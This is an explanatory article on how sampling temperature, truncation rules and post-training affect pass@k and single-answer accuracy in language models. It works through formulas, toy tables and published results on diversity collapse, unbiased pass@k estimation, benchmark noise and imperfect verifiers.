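# Pass@k and Answer Quality Across Sampling Temperatures in Reasoning, Code and Creative Writing

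## How temperature, repeated sampling and post-training work

Sampling temperature controls how much a language model's answers to the same prompt vary. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. Temperature affects pass@k because extra answers only help if they differ. When they do, the gain can be large. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that one coding model solved 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, with one answer per problem and 56% with 250.

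Most models in everyday use have had post-training, which is further training after they learn to predict text, and it often makes their answers more alike. Post-training can therefore improve a model's first answer while making additional samples less useful. The same concern applies to fiction and poetry, where evaluations rely on readers' ratings because no program can check whether an answer is correct.

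### From scores to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the cycle repeats with the new token added to the text. Temperature, written T, enters just before the softmax and divides every score:

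probability of token i = exp(scoreᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ / T)

or softmax(score/T) for short. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, credit the technique to work by Ackley and colleagues in 1985.

Suppose the text so far is "The sky is" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens.

| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
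| blue | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| grey | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| green | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

At T = 1, the odds of "blue" against "green" are about 7.4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares those odds to about 55 to 1, and doubling it reduces them to their square root, about 2.7 to 1. The ranking never changes, so "blue" stays more likely than "green" however high the temperature.

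At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software picks the top-scoring token every time instead. Each attempt then gives the same text, which makes repeated sampling pointless. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, therefore drew one answer per question at T = 0 and 1,024 at every other temperature they tried. At very high T all tokens approach equal probability, and nearly all of the tens of thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary are wrong at any given step.

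Output degrades well before that extreme. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, became incoherent even at T = 1, and attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tokens that are individually improbable but collectively common. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that default temperatures now mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0. At 1.3, some of the open models in that study often ran on until they hit the length limit, or stopped without stating an answer.

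The usual remedy is to remove the tail of unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as "nucleus sampling", keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "blue" and "grey" together reach 0.91, so top-p removes "green". Min-p, from *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

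The difference shows when a model is nearly certain. Nguyen and colleagues give real probabilities for the word that ends a sentence about rainbows and the dispersion of... At T = 1, "light" has 98.3%. At T = 3 it falls to 34.4%, while "sunlight" climbs from 1.3% to 8.1% and words such as "water" and "moisture" reach about 3% each. Top-p leaves those last two in the draw. Min-p removes everything except "light" and "sunlight". (The figures fit a min-p of 0.1, which puts the cut at 3.44%, a hair above "water" at 3.4%.)

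Both rules depend on token probabilities, which temperature changes, so the order of the steps matters, as La Rosa points out. If top-p of 0.9 comes first in the sky example, "green" is removed before T = 2 can raise its probability. If T = 2 comes first, "blue" and "grey" sum to only 0.81, so "green" is kept, with a probability of 0.186. A removed token has probability zero, so no number of samples will produce it at that step. A reported temperature is therefore hard to interpret without the truncation rule.

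### Success over many attempts

Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. For one problem, call it p. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, one attempt succeeds 2% of the time, ten attempts 18% and a hundred 87%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who took the metric from work by Kulal and colleagues in 2019, illustrate the range with three programming problems. A single sample from their model, Codex, passes the tests for these problems with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives:

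| p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.183 | 0.867 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |

Pass@100 saturates quickly as p rises, so training that lifts p from 0.17 to 0.9 greatly improves pass@1 but leaves pass@100 almost unchanged. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) builds on this point and argues that once a model occasionally solves a problem, further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@k at large k but can keep narrowing the model's answers.

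A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over many problems, and the average hides how success is spread. Take a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 0.5 at k = 1 and still 0.5 at k = 100. A model that solves every problem half the time also scores 0.5 at k = 1, but 0.999 at k = 10. This is how a model with the worse pass@1 can end up ahead at large k, a pattern that turns up when researchers compare models before and after reinforcement learning. On the 164 problems of their HumanEval benchmark, Chen and colleagues solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. (Published curves normally use a corrected estimator, because putting a measured success rate into the formula above gives a biased result.)

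Pass@k also assumes there is a verifier, such as unit tests or a reference answer, that decides whether an answer is correct. It measures only whether at least one sample is correct, so a hundred copies of the same correct answer score the same as a hundred different correct answers.

### What each kind of training rewards

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient running example because its developers released checkpoints from every stage. Its main models go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 of these checkpoints on 15 tasks, all at T = 0.6. It measured how much the answers differed in meaning by the average distance between their numerical representations.

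A base model has learned only to predict text. Its training raises the probability of whichever token came next in a passage, over trillions of tokens (about six trillion in Olmo 3's first stage). This favors correct proofs over wrong ones only insofar as the passages contain more correct proofs. The variety of a base model's answers reflects the variety of its training text, so if nearly every textbook solves an equation one way, that way dominates. Output can also become less varied as the model generates it. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable, which helps explain why methods designed to find the most probable text get stuck in loops.

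Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but trains on prompts paired with model answers. It rewards matching the demonstration token by token, so an equally good answer that takes another route gets no credit. How much the model's output narrows depends heavily on who wrote the demonstrations. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by just two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues found that it lost 62% of the base model's diversity at this stage. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the already narrowed Think checkpoint but was fine-tuned on a wider mix of sources, and it ended this stage with 38% less diversity than the base model. Fine-tuning can also increase diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out more varied than the target data and others less, and that fine-tuning can bring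 either kind closer to the target.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Both methods reward the answers judges prefer and give no credit for variety. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators also systematically favour familiar text. In Olmo 3, DPO reduced diversity by a further 23 points in the Instruct model but only 4 in the Think model, which already had little diversity before DPO.

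There is a mathematical reason why even a small preference can go a long way. Maximising reward alone collapses a model onto whatever scores best, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe, so developers commonly add a penalty, of weight β, for drifting from the starting model. With the standard penalty, the ideal end point gives each answer a probability proportional to

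(its starting probability) × exp(reward / β)

Here β divides rewards in the same way that temperature divides scores. A reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by 7.4 at β = 0.05 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. GX-Chen et al. (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself causes the collapse, whichever algorithm optimises it.

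Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a judge to score answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version in which an answer earns 1 if its final result is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the method used to reach it. The model samples answers to a training problem, the program scores them, and an update makes the correct ones more probable and the incorrect ones less so. The starting model may be a base model or one that has already had other post-training. Yue and colleagues used base models for mathematics and fine-tuned ones for code.

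Under the formula above, every correct answer gets the same multiplier, so a method that was a thousand times rarer than another would stay a thousand times rarer, and the imbalance would not worsen. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, agree that a correct-or-incorrect reward does not inherently favour concentration. They attribute it to the training loop, where updates reinforce only what the model happens to sample. They drew 16 answers per problem, which gives a method with a 1% share about a 15% chance of appearing and a method with a 0.1% share a chance of under 2%. A method with a small early lead is sampled and reinforced more, which makes it still more likely to be sampled, while its rivals stop receiving updates. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another cause. A real model cannot exactly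 reproduce its old distribution with the wrong answers removed, and hard optimisation for correctness then tends to settle on a few safe outputs.

RLVR doesn't explain all of the narrowing, though. When Olmo 3's developers applied it directly to the base model, the resulting model kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, compared with 38% for the finished Think model and 34% for Instruct. But the average covers very different tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity in the reinforcement-learning stage alone.

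### When two answers are the same solution

These diversity figures fall both when a model stops making varied mistakes and when its correct answers become more alike. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on one instruction-following benchmark but only 38% on a set of short Python problems. Studying the loss that matters for repeated sampling requires comparing correct answers with each other, with a rule for when two of them are the same.

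A solution mode is a class of correct answers that solve a problem in the same way, under a stated rule for what counts as the same. For example, one problem that d'Aliberti and colleagues use from the number puzzle Countdown asks for an expression that equals 18 and uses 3, 6 and 9 once each. Both 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × 9 ÷ 3 are correct, and they belong to different modes because one adds while the other multiplies and divides. Reordering the sum as 9 + 6 + 3 does not create a new mode. Rules differ between papers. d'Aliberti and colleagues ignore the order of numbers in a sum or product. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, also ignore grouping, so they count (3 + 6) + 9 and (3 + 9) + 6 as one mode. A finer rule counts more modes, so there are more that can be lost.

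### Rare, or out of reach

If a trained model answers 3 + 6 + 9 in each of a hundred samples, its pass@100 on the puzzle is perfect. The route through division might still have a probability of one in a thousand, in which case a few thousand samples would probably include it, or one in a billion, in which case nobody will ever see it. The hundred samples look the same in both cases. Strict impossibility is not a useful standard here because, as Yue and colleagues note, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution given enough attempts. The relevant standard is whether the model can produce a solution within a sampling budget someone could pay for.

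There are examples on both sides. Zhou and Li trained a small model on Countdown problems such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, where 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 both work. For openings that the trained model rarely chose, they supplied the first number and operator and let it continue. The rate at which it completed a valid solution with that opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%, so much of what the model had lost was the start of these solutions. By contrast, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports score gaps above 14 between options that a model should have picked equally often. A gap of 14 means odds of 1.2 million to one at T = 1 and about 1,100 to one at T = 2.

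Raising the temperature can help reveal solutions that a model rarely starts, but it also raises the chance of an error at every later token. If an opening token is a thousand times less likely than the favourite at T = 1, it is only about 32 times less likely at T = 2. Suppose 200 tokens remain, and the higher temperature raises the chance of a fatal error at each from 0.1% to 2%. The model then starts the solution far more often, but its chance of completing it without a fatal error falls from 82% to under 2%. d'Aliberti and colleagues find that raising the temperature can expose more modes, though it sometimes reduces accuracy. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at sampling time alone cannot undo the narrowing of outputs, but their main comparison keeps the temperature at 0.6 throughout.

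When training makes a model's answers more alike, the correct solutions missing from its samples may be merely rare or out of practical reach. Raising the temperature can only partly distinguish the two. A solution that reappears at a higher temperature was only rare, but if it does not reappear, it may be out of reach or the text may have become incoherent before reaching it.

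## Estimating pass@k from a finite number of samples

An evaluator never sees a model's true success rate p on a problem, only a finite number of samples, some of them correct. The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to draw five samples per problem and check whether any is correct, as Kulal and colleagues did. This gives the right answer on average, but each problem contributes a bare 0 or 1, so the score is noisy. Chen and colleagues introduced the estimator that later work, including that of Brown and colleagues, has adopted:

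1. Draw n samples for each problem, where n is at least k. (Chen and colleagues used n = 200 for k up to 100.)
2. Count the correct ones, c.
3. Compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
4. Average the results over all problems.

The formula comes from counting subsets. The n samples contain C(n, k) sets of k attempts, and a set fails only if all its members come from the n − c incorrect samples, which is true of C(n − c, k) sets. The fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the share of sets that fail, and one minus it is the share that succeed. Each set consists of k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected share of failing sets is also (1 − p)^k and the estimate is unbiased. If there are fewer than k incorrect samples, every set includes a correct one and the estimate is 1.

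Take n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5. There are 252 sets of five, and 56 of them avoid both correct samples, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. (C(200, 100) has 59 digits, so the code that Chen and colleagues published multiplies simple factors instead. Here they are 5/10 × 4/9 = 0.222, the chance that a set misses both correct samples.)

Putting c/n = 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 0.672. This formula treats the samples as drawn with replacement, so the same failure can turn up twice in one set of five. We can't tell from a single run which figure is better, because 0.672 would be exactly right if p were 0.2. The bias appears over many runs, because c varies. The table shows every outcome for ten samples when p = 0.2.

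| Correct samples | Chance of this count | Subset formula | c/n plugged in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 0.996 or more | 0.969 or more |
| Weighted average | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

The subset formula averages to the true value, while the plug-in version averages about eight points too low. Chen and colleagues found that some of this gap remains even when n is more than five times k. With the plug-in version, a team could raise its reported score just by drawing more samples from the same model.

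The formula also requires n to count independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes coding-agent implementations of pass@k that set n to the number of unit tests run on a single submission and c to the number passed. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, although it doesn't work. In the paper's synthetic benchmark, this error produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 where the correct calculation gave 0.00 to 0.12.

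### Zero successes and very large k

If none of the n samples is correct, the pass@k estimate is 0 for every k up to n, even though the model's true success rate per sample, p, may be above zero. With 1,024 samples per problem, a budget that Yue and colleagues consider realistic, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^1024. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 0.29%, or one in 340, which 3/n approximates well. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts on average will look unsolved in about 36% of such experiments.

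The same caution applies to comparisons between models. If two models each solve a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and we draw 1,024 samples from each, exactly one of them will solve it nearly half the time. A list of problems that "only model A can solve" will therefore include some that model B can also solve but missed by chance.

Scores are especially fragile when k is close to n. With exactly one correct sample, the formula reduces to k/n. At n = k = 1,024, one lucky sample therefore moves a problem from 0 to 1, which adds 3.3 points to the score on a 30-problem benchmark. With the same n but k = 128, it adds 0.4 points. The right-hand end of a pass@k curve is usually its least reliable part, so it is worth drawing several times more samples than the largest k of interest when compute allows.

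The formula is undefined when k exceeds n, so pass@k must be extrapolated. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k. The fitted points come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and the true curve may not be straight. They instead assume that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the success counts. A problem with no successes then gets a small estimated success rate, informed by the other problems, instead of zero.

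They also use more of the sampling budget on the hardest problems, since at large k it hardly matters whether an easy problem has a success rate of 0.25 or 0.75. When checked against 10,000 real samples per problem, their predictions matched or beat those of earlier methods. But the predictions depend on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero, where there is the least data.

### What else moves a score

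Many disputes about reasoning models rest on results from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated small reasoning models on AIME and other benchmarks using one standard set-up. They ran each model on AIME with ten random seeds, the numbers that initialise the random draws. The table gives pass@1 for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and four versions that other groups trained further with reinforcement learning. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

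| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The re-evaluation did not reproduce the gains of 10 to 15% that the Open-RS developers had reported on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. That seems a little too strict about FastCuRL. Averaging ten runs makes the standard error about three times smaller than for a single run, so FastCuRL's 4.7-point gain on AIME 2025 is a bit over two standard errors. Reinforcement learning produced larger gains in models that started from a base model. One of them, Oat-Zero-7B, rose from 64.3 to 79.4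 on MATH500 and from 20.7 to 28.0 on AIME 2024, but only from 8.7 to 8.8 on AIME 2025.

MATH500 has 500 questions, and its scores vary much less between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. A pass@k experiment with hundreds of samples per problem already contains hundreds of runs, so the choice of seed has little effect at k = 1, but estimates become noisy again as k approaches n.

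More runs reduce only one kind of uncertainty. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) simulated two models with true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 runs, the better model scored higher 84% of the time, and it took about 200 runs to raise that to 95%. They recommend reporting an interval around each score and declaring no winner when the intervals overlap.

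They also found that rankings by pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 on AIME often did not settle within 80 runs. However, they counted a ranking as settled only when it matched the ranking by average accuracy. Pass@8 can order models differently, so some of the apparent instability may be a real difference between the two measures.

The choice of questions adds a second source of uncertainty, which drawing more samples per question doesn't reduce. If a model solves 80% of problems at some large k, the standard error from this choice is about 7 points with 30 problems, 3 points with HumanEval's 164, and 1 point with the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. Comparing two models on the same questions removes part of this error, because the difficulty of the questions affects both scores.

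Evaluation settings also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing top-p alone moved accuracy by up to 8 points, while temperature moved it by up to 15. Running one model on different hardware also changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. Cutting the maximum answer length lowers scores, especially for models that reason at length, because a model that runs out of tokens before stating an answer gets no credit. Removing the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, hurt models trained to expect it.

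Prompt format can matter even more for base models. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K. The model scored 0.08% with instructions alone and 18.27% with three worked examples in the prompt. Given only instructions, it often produced the requested answer tags with nothing sensible between them.

Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples so that they could use the same prompt before and after training. They sampled at T = 0.6 with top-p = 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. These choices are reasonable, but a pass@k curve describes a model under particular settings, including the prompt.

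### When someone can use the correct answer

A user benefits from a correct answer among k samples only if they can find it. With a perfect verifier they always can, so pass@k is the success rate they get. Proof checkers come closest to a perfect verifier. Brown and colleagues used one for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Unit tests are often good enough for code, but they can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the tests.

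Tests that accept wrong programs do more damage as k grows, because each extra sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Suppose 1% of samples are correct, and the tests pass every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones. A user who submits the first program to pass succeeds 9.2% of the time with ten samples, close to the pass@10 of 9.6%. With a thousand samples, pass@k is nearly 100%, but the user's success rate is only about 50% because about half of the programs that pass are wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives more generally that an imperfect verifier performs almost as well as a perfect one at small sampling budgets, while false acceptances limit success at large ones.

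Often there is no verifier. A student who asks for help with a mathematics problem, for example, doesn't have the benchmark's answer key. The user or the software must then choose one answer without knowing which is right. Majority vote picks the most common final answer. Best-of-n uses a second model to score the samples and picks the one with the highest score. A hypothetical test with four questions and five samples per question shows how these two methods differ from pass@5.

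| Correct answer | Five sampled answers | Pass@5 | Majority vote | Ranking model's pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 42, 42, 40, 42, 42 | solved | 42 (right) | 42 (right) |
| 15 | 15, 18, 21, 15, 12 | solved | 15 (right) | 18 (wrong) |
| 7 | 9, 9, 7, 9, 9 | solved | 9 (wrong) | 7 (right) |
| 60 | 50, 64, 50, 60, 50 | solved | 50 (wrong) | 50 (wrong) |

Pass@5 is 100%, while voting and ranking each score 50%. A single sample would be right 40% of the time. Voting works on the second question even though only two of five samples are correct, because the wrong answers differ from each other. It fails on the third because the model repeats the same mistake, and more samples would only make that wrong answer more likely to win. The ranking model can select a correct answer that appears rarely, but it can also select a persuasive wrong one.

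Real results follow the same pattern. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports majority-vote results on GSM8K questions where 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. Voting was right 99.7% of the time when most samples were correct and 19.3% of the time when most were wrong, which was slightly worse than picking a sample at random.

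Hou compared several selection methods on the same 32 samples for each of 512 GSM8K questions:

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| One sample | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Best of 32, perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| Best of 32, 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Best of 32, 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |

The perfect verifier's score equals pass@32, as it must. The score falls steeply when a few verdicts are reversed, which makes sense for hard questions. If 2 of 32 samples are correct and a tenth of the verdicts are reversed, the verifier accepts about three wrong answers, which then outnumber the correct ones.

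*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the "generation-verification gap" as the difference between pass@k and the success rate after selection. This gap can grow very large. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised the pass@k of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 82.9% to 98.44% by going from 100 samples to 10,000. The voting and ranking methods they tried, which work without the answer key, gained little from the extra correct answers. The largest improvement among these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

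Choosing a correct sample is even harder when a question has several valid answers, because correct samples can split the vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) studies causal-reasoning problems of this kind. Eight samples included a correct answer 51.8% of the time, but the best general-purpose ranking model selected one only 30.5% of the time. A symbolic checker built for the task selected one about 42% of the time.

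Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to probe the limits of what a model can solve, not to measure its practical usefulness. For that purpose, it is reasonable to ignore the difficulty of picking a correct answer from the samples, although in mathematics a lucky guess at the final answer also counts as a success. A company choosing a model for its customers needs to know how often the selected answer is correct.

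If customers will see every answer, the company may want a stricter measure, such as the probability that all k samples are correct, which *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists alongside pass@k. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on a problem has a pass@10 of almost exactly 1, but it gets all ten attempts right only 35% of the time.

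## Choosing a temperature for a single attempt

The best temperature for a single attempt is the one with the highest pass@1. Guides have long recommended low temperatures for precise work and high ones for poetry or brainstorming, usually without data. Renze and Guven (2024) tested the advice about precise work in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. They gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, multiple-choice questions on science, law, medicine, mathematics and other subjects. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

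Accuracy barely changed with temperature. In the largest run, GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 questions, and the differences between temperatures were not statistically significant (p = 0.403). The other eight models showed the same result on 100 questions, as did GPT-3.5 under five prompting methods, which ranged from asking only for the letter of the answer to step-by-step reasoning with self-criticism. Renze and Guven therefore recommended T = 0, which makes answers reproducible with no apparent loss of accuracy.

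The study tested only GPT-3.5 above T = 1. The model's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at around T = 1.6. Random guessing would score 20 to 25% on most of these questions, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving readable answers.

The flat result comes from multiple-choice questions, so it may not apply to tasks such as writing code. A model can reach the right letter through flawed reasoning, whereas one bad token can break a program. The lack of a significant change also doesn't rule out a small one. Most of the models did slightly worse as the temperature rose, and the statistical test treated the scores at each temperature as if they came from different questions, which makes a small, steady decline hard to detect.

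Results for newer models are similar, with exceptions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares T = 0 with T = 1 for four recent open models on 1,094 knowledge questions, and the rate of complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tests six models on mechanical engineering tasks. Temperatures from 0 to 1 made almost no difference to two Gemma 4 models, but the others did worse at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning. One model, gpt-oss:20b, improved with temperature when it reasoned at medium effort. The paper treats this as a general rule for reasoning models, but a result from one model is weak evidence for that.

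### Why the average hardly moves

Wu and colleagues measured average accuracy much more precisely, with 1,024 samples per question at each temperature up to 1.2. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the averages on five benchmarks were still nearly identical across temperatures. They attribute this to the easy questions, which the model solves at any temperature and which dominate the average.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 questions 95% of the time at every temperature. On the other 40, a higher temperature raises its success rate fivefold, from 0.2% to 1%, but average accuracy only rises from 57.1% to 57.4%. The improvement matters far more to someone who draws hundreds of samples, which is why Wu and colleagues reject the conclusion that temperature has no effect on reasoning.

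Gains and losses on different questions can also cancel out. For example, two questions might each depend on a single choice between a right token and a wrong one. At T = 1, the model picks the right token 70% of the time on question A and 30% on question B.

| Chance of a correct answer | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question A | 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Question B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
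| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The cancellation is exact here because the two questions mirror each other. With three questions like A for every one like B, accuracy would fall from 75% at T = 0 to 60% at T = 1, so a model whose most likely answer is correct on most questions does best at a low temperature. In practice there may be few questions of either sort, since Renze and Guven found that accuracy on individual questions clustered near 0 and 1, which leaves little room for temperature to change it.

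Two of the problem sets, law-school analytical reasoning and SAT mathematics, did show significant differences. In follow-up tests, both differences came from T = 0, where GPT-3.5 got individual questions either always right or always wrong. From 0.1 upwards it had mixed results on the same questions, but the averages stayed about the same.

### One peak per question

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured these question-by-question changes in four models (two sizes of Qwen3, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B). They used programming problems from LiveCodeBench, mathematics problems from MATH-500, and Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test about what characters believe about each other's beliefs. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures from 0.075 to 4.2.

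The chance of solving a question almost always had a single peak as temperature varied. At T = 0 a model writes the same answer each time, provided that nothing else (such as rounding differences between runs) introduces randomness. Its success rate is therefore 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At very high temperatures the success rate falls towards 0, or towards the guessing rate on multiple choice. A curve with a single peak must then either start at 1 and decline, or start at 0, rise to a peak and then decline.

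A toy calculation shows how the peak arises from the trade-off between starting a rare solution and finishing it without an error. Suppose the right solution starts with a token that scores 2 below the top-scoring token, which leads to a wrong answer. Another 200 tokens follow the right first token, and at each of them the only alternative to the right token is a fatal error that scores 8 lower.

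| T | Right opening | No error in the next 200 tokens | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 100% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 93.5% | 11.1% |
| 1.25 | 16.8% | 71.7% | 12.1% |
| 1.5 | 20.9% | 38.2% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

If the right opening were already the favourite, heat could only hurt, and the curve would start at 1 and decline.

Orly and colleagues also found many questions that a model fails at T = 0 but solves most often just above it. These tend to be easy questions where the top-scoring path is wrong but leads by only a small margin. If the right opening scores only 0.02 below the top-scoring one, the model never picks it at T = 0 but picks it 45% of the time at T = 0.1. A low positive temperature can therefore beat T = 0 on such questions, although its average effect also depends on losses on other questions.

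The peaks for very hard questions are less certain. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 1,500 samples contain only one or two correct answers, so a peak could easily appear at the wrong temperature. Orly and colleagues acknowledge this and use a more careful statistical analysis for these questions. This uncertainty hardly matters for a single attempt, because such questions contribute almost nothing to pass@1, but it matters when choosing a temperature for large k.

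### Why some models tolerate more heat

Yue and colleagues found that their base model lost accuracy above T = 1, as its text became more random and less coherent, while the version trained with RLVR stayed relatively stable. They therefore ran their main experiments at T = 0.6, where both models performed well.

The RLVR model's next-token probabilities are more peaked, which means the favoured token's score is further above the rest. Sampling divides every score by the temperature, so a temperature above 1 shrinks these gaps. If training multiplied all of a model's scores by 1.5, the trained model at T = 1.5 would have exactly the same probabilities as the original at T = 1. In the toy calculation, the chance of getting through 200 tokens at T = 1.5 would rise from 38% to 94%.

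Real training doesn't multiply every score by the same number, but measurements by Yue and colleagues suggest an effect of about this size. They compared the two models' entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. On AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the RLVR model had an entropy of 0.22 at T = 0.6. They had to raise its temperature to 0.9, one and a half times as high, to reach the base model's level of about 0.47. The output of two models at the same temperature can therefore differ a lot in randomness.

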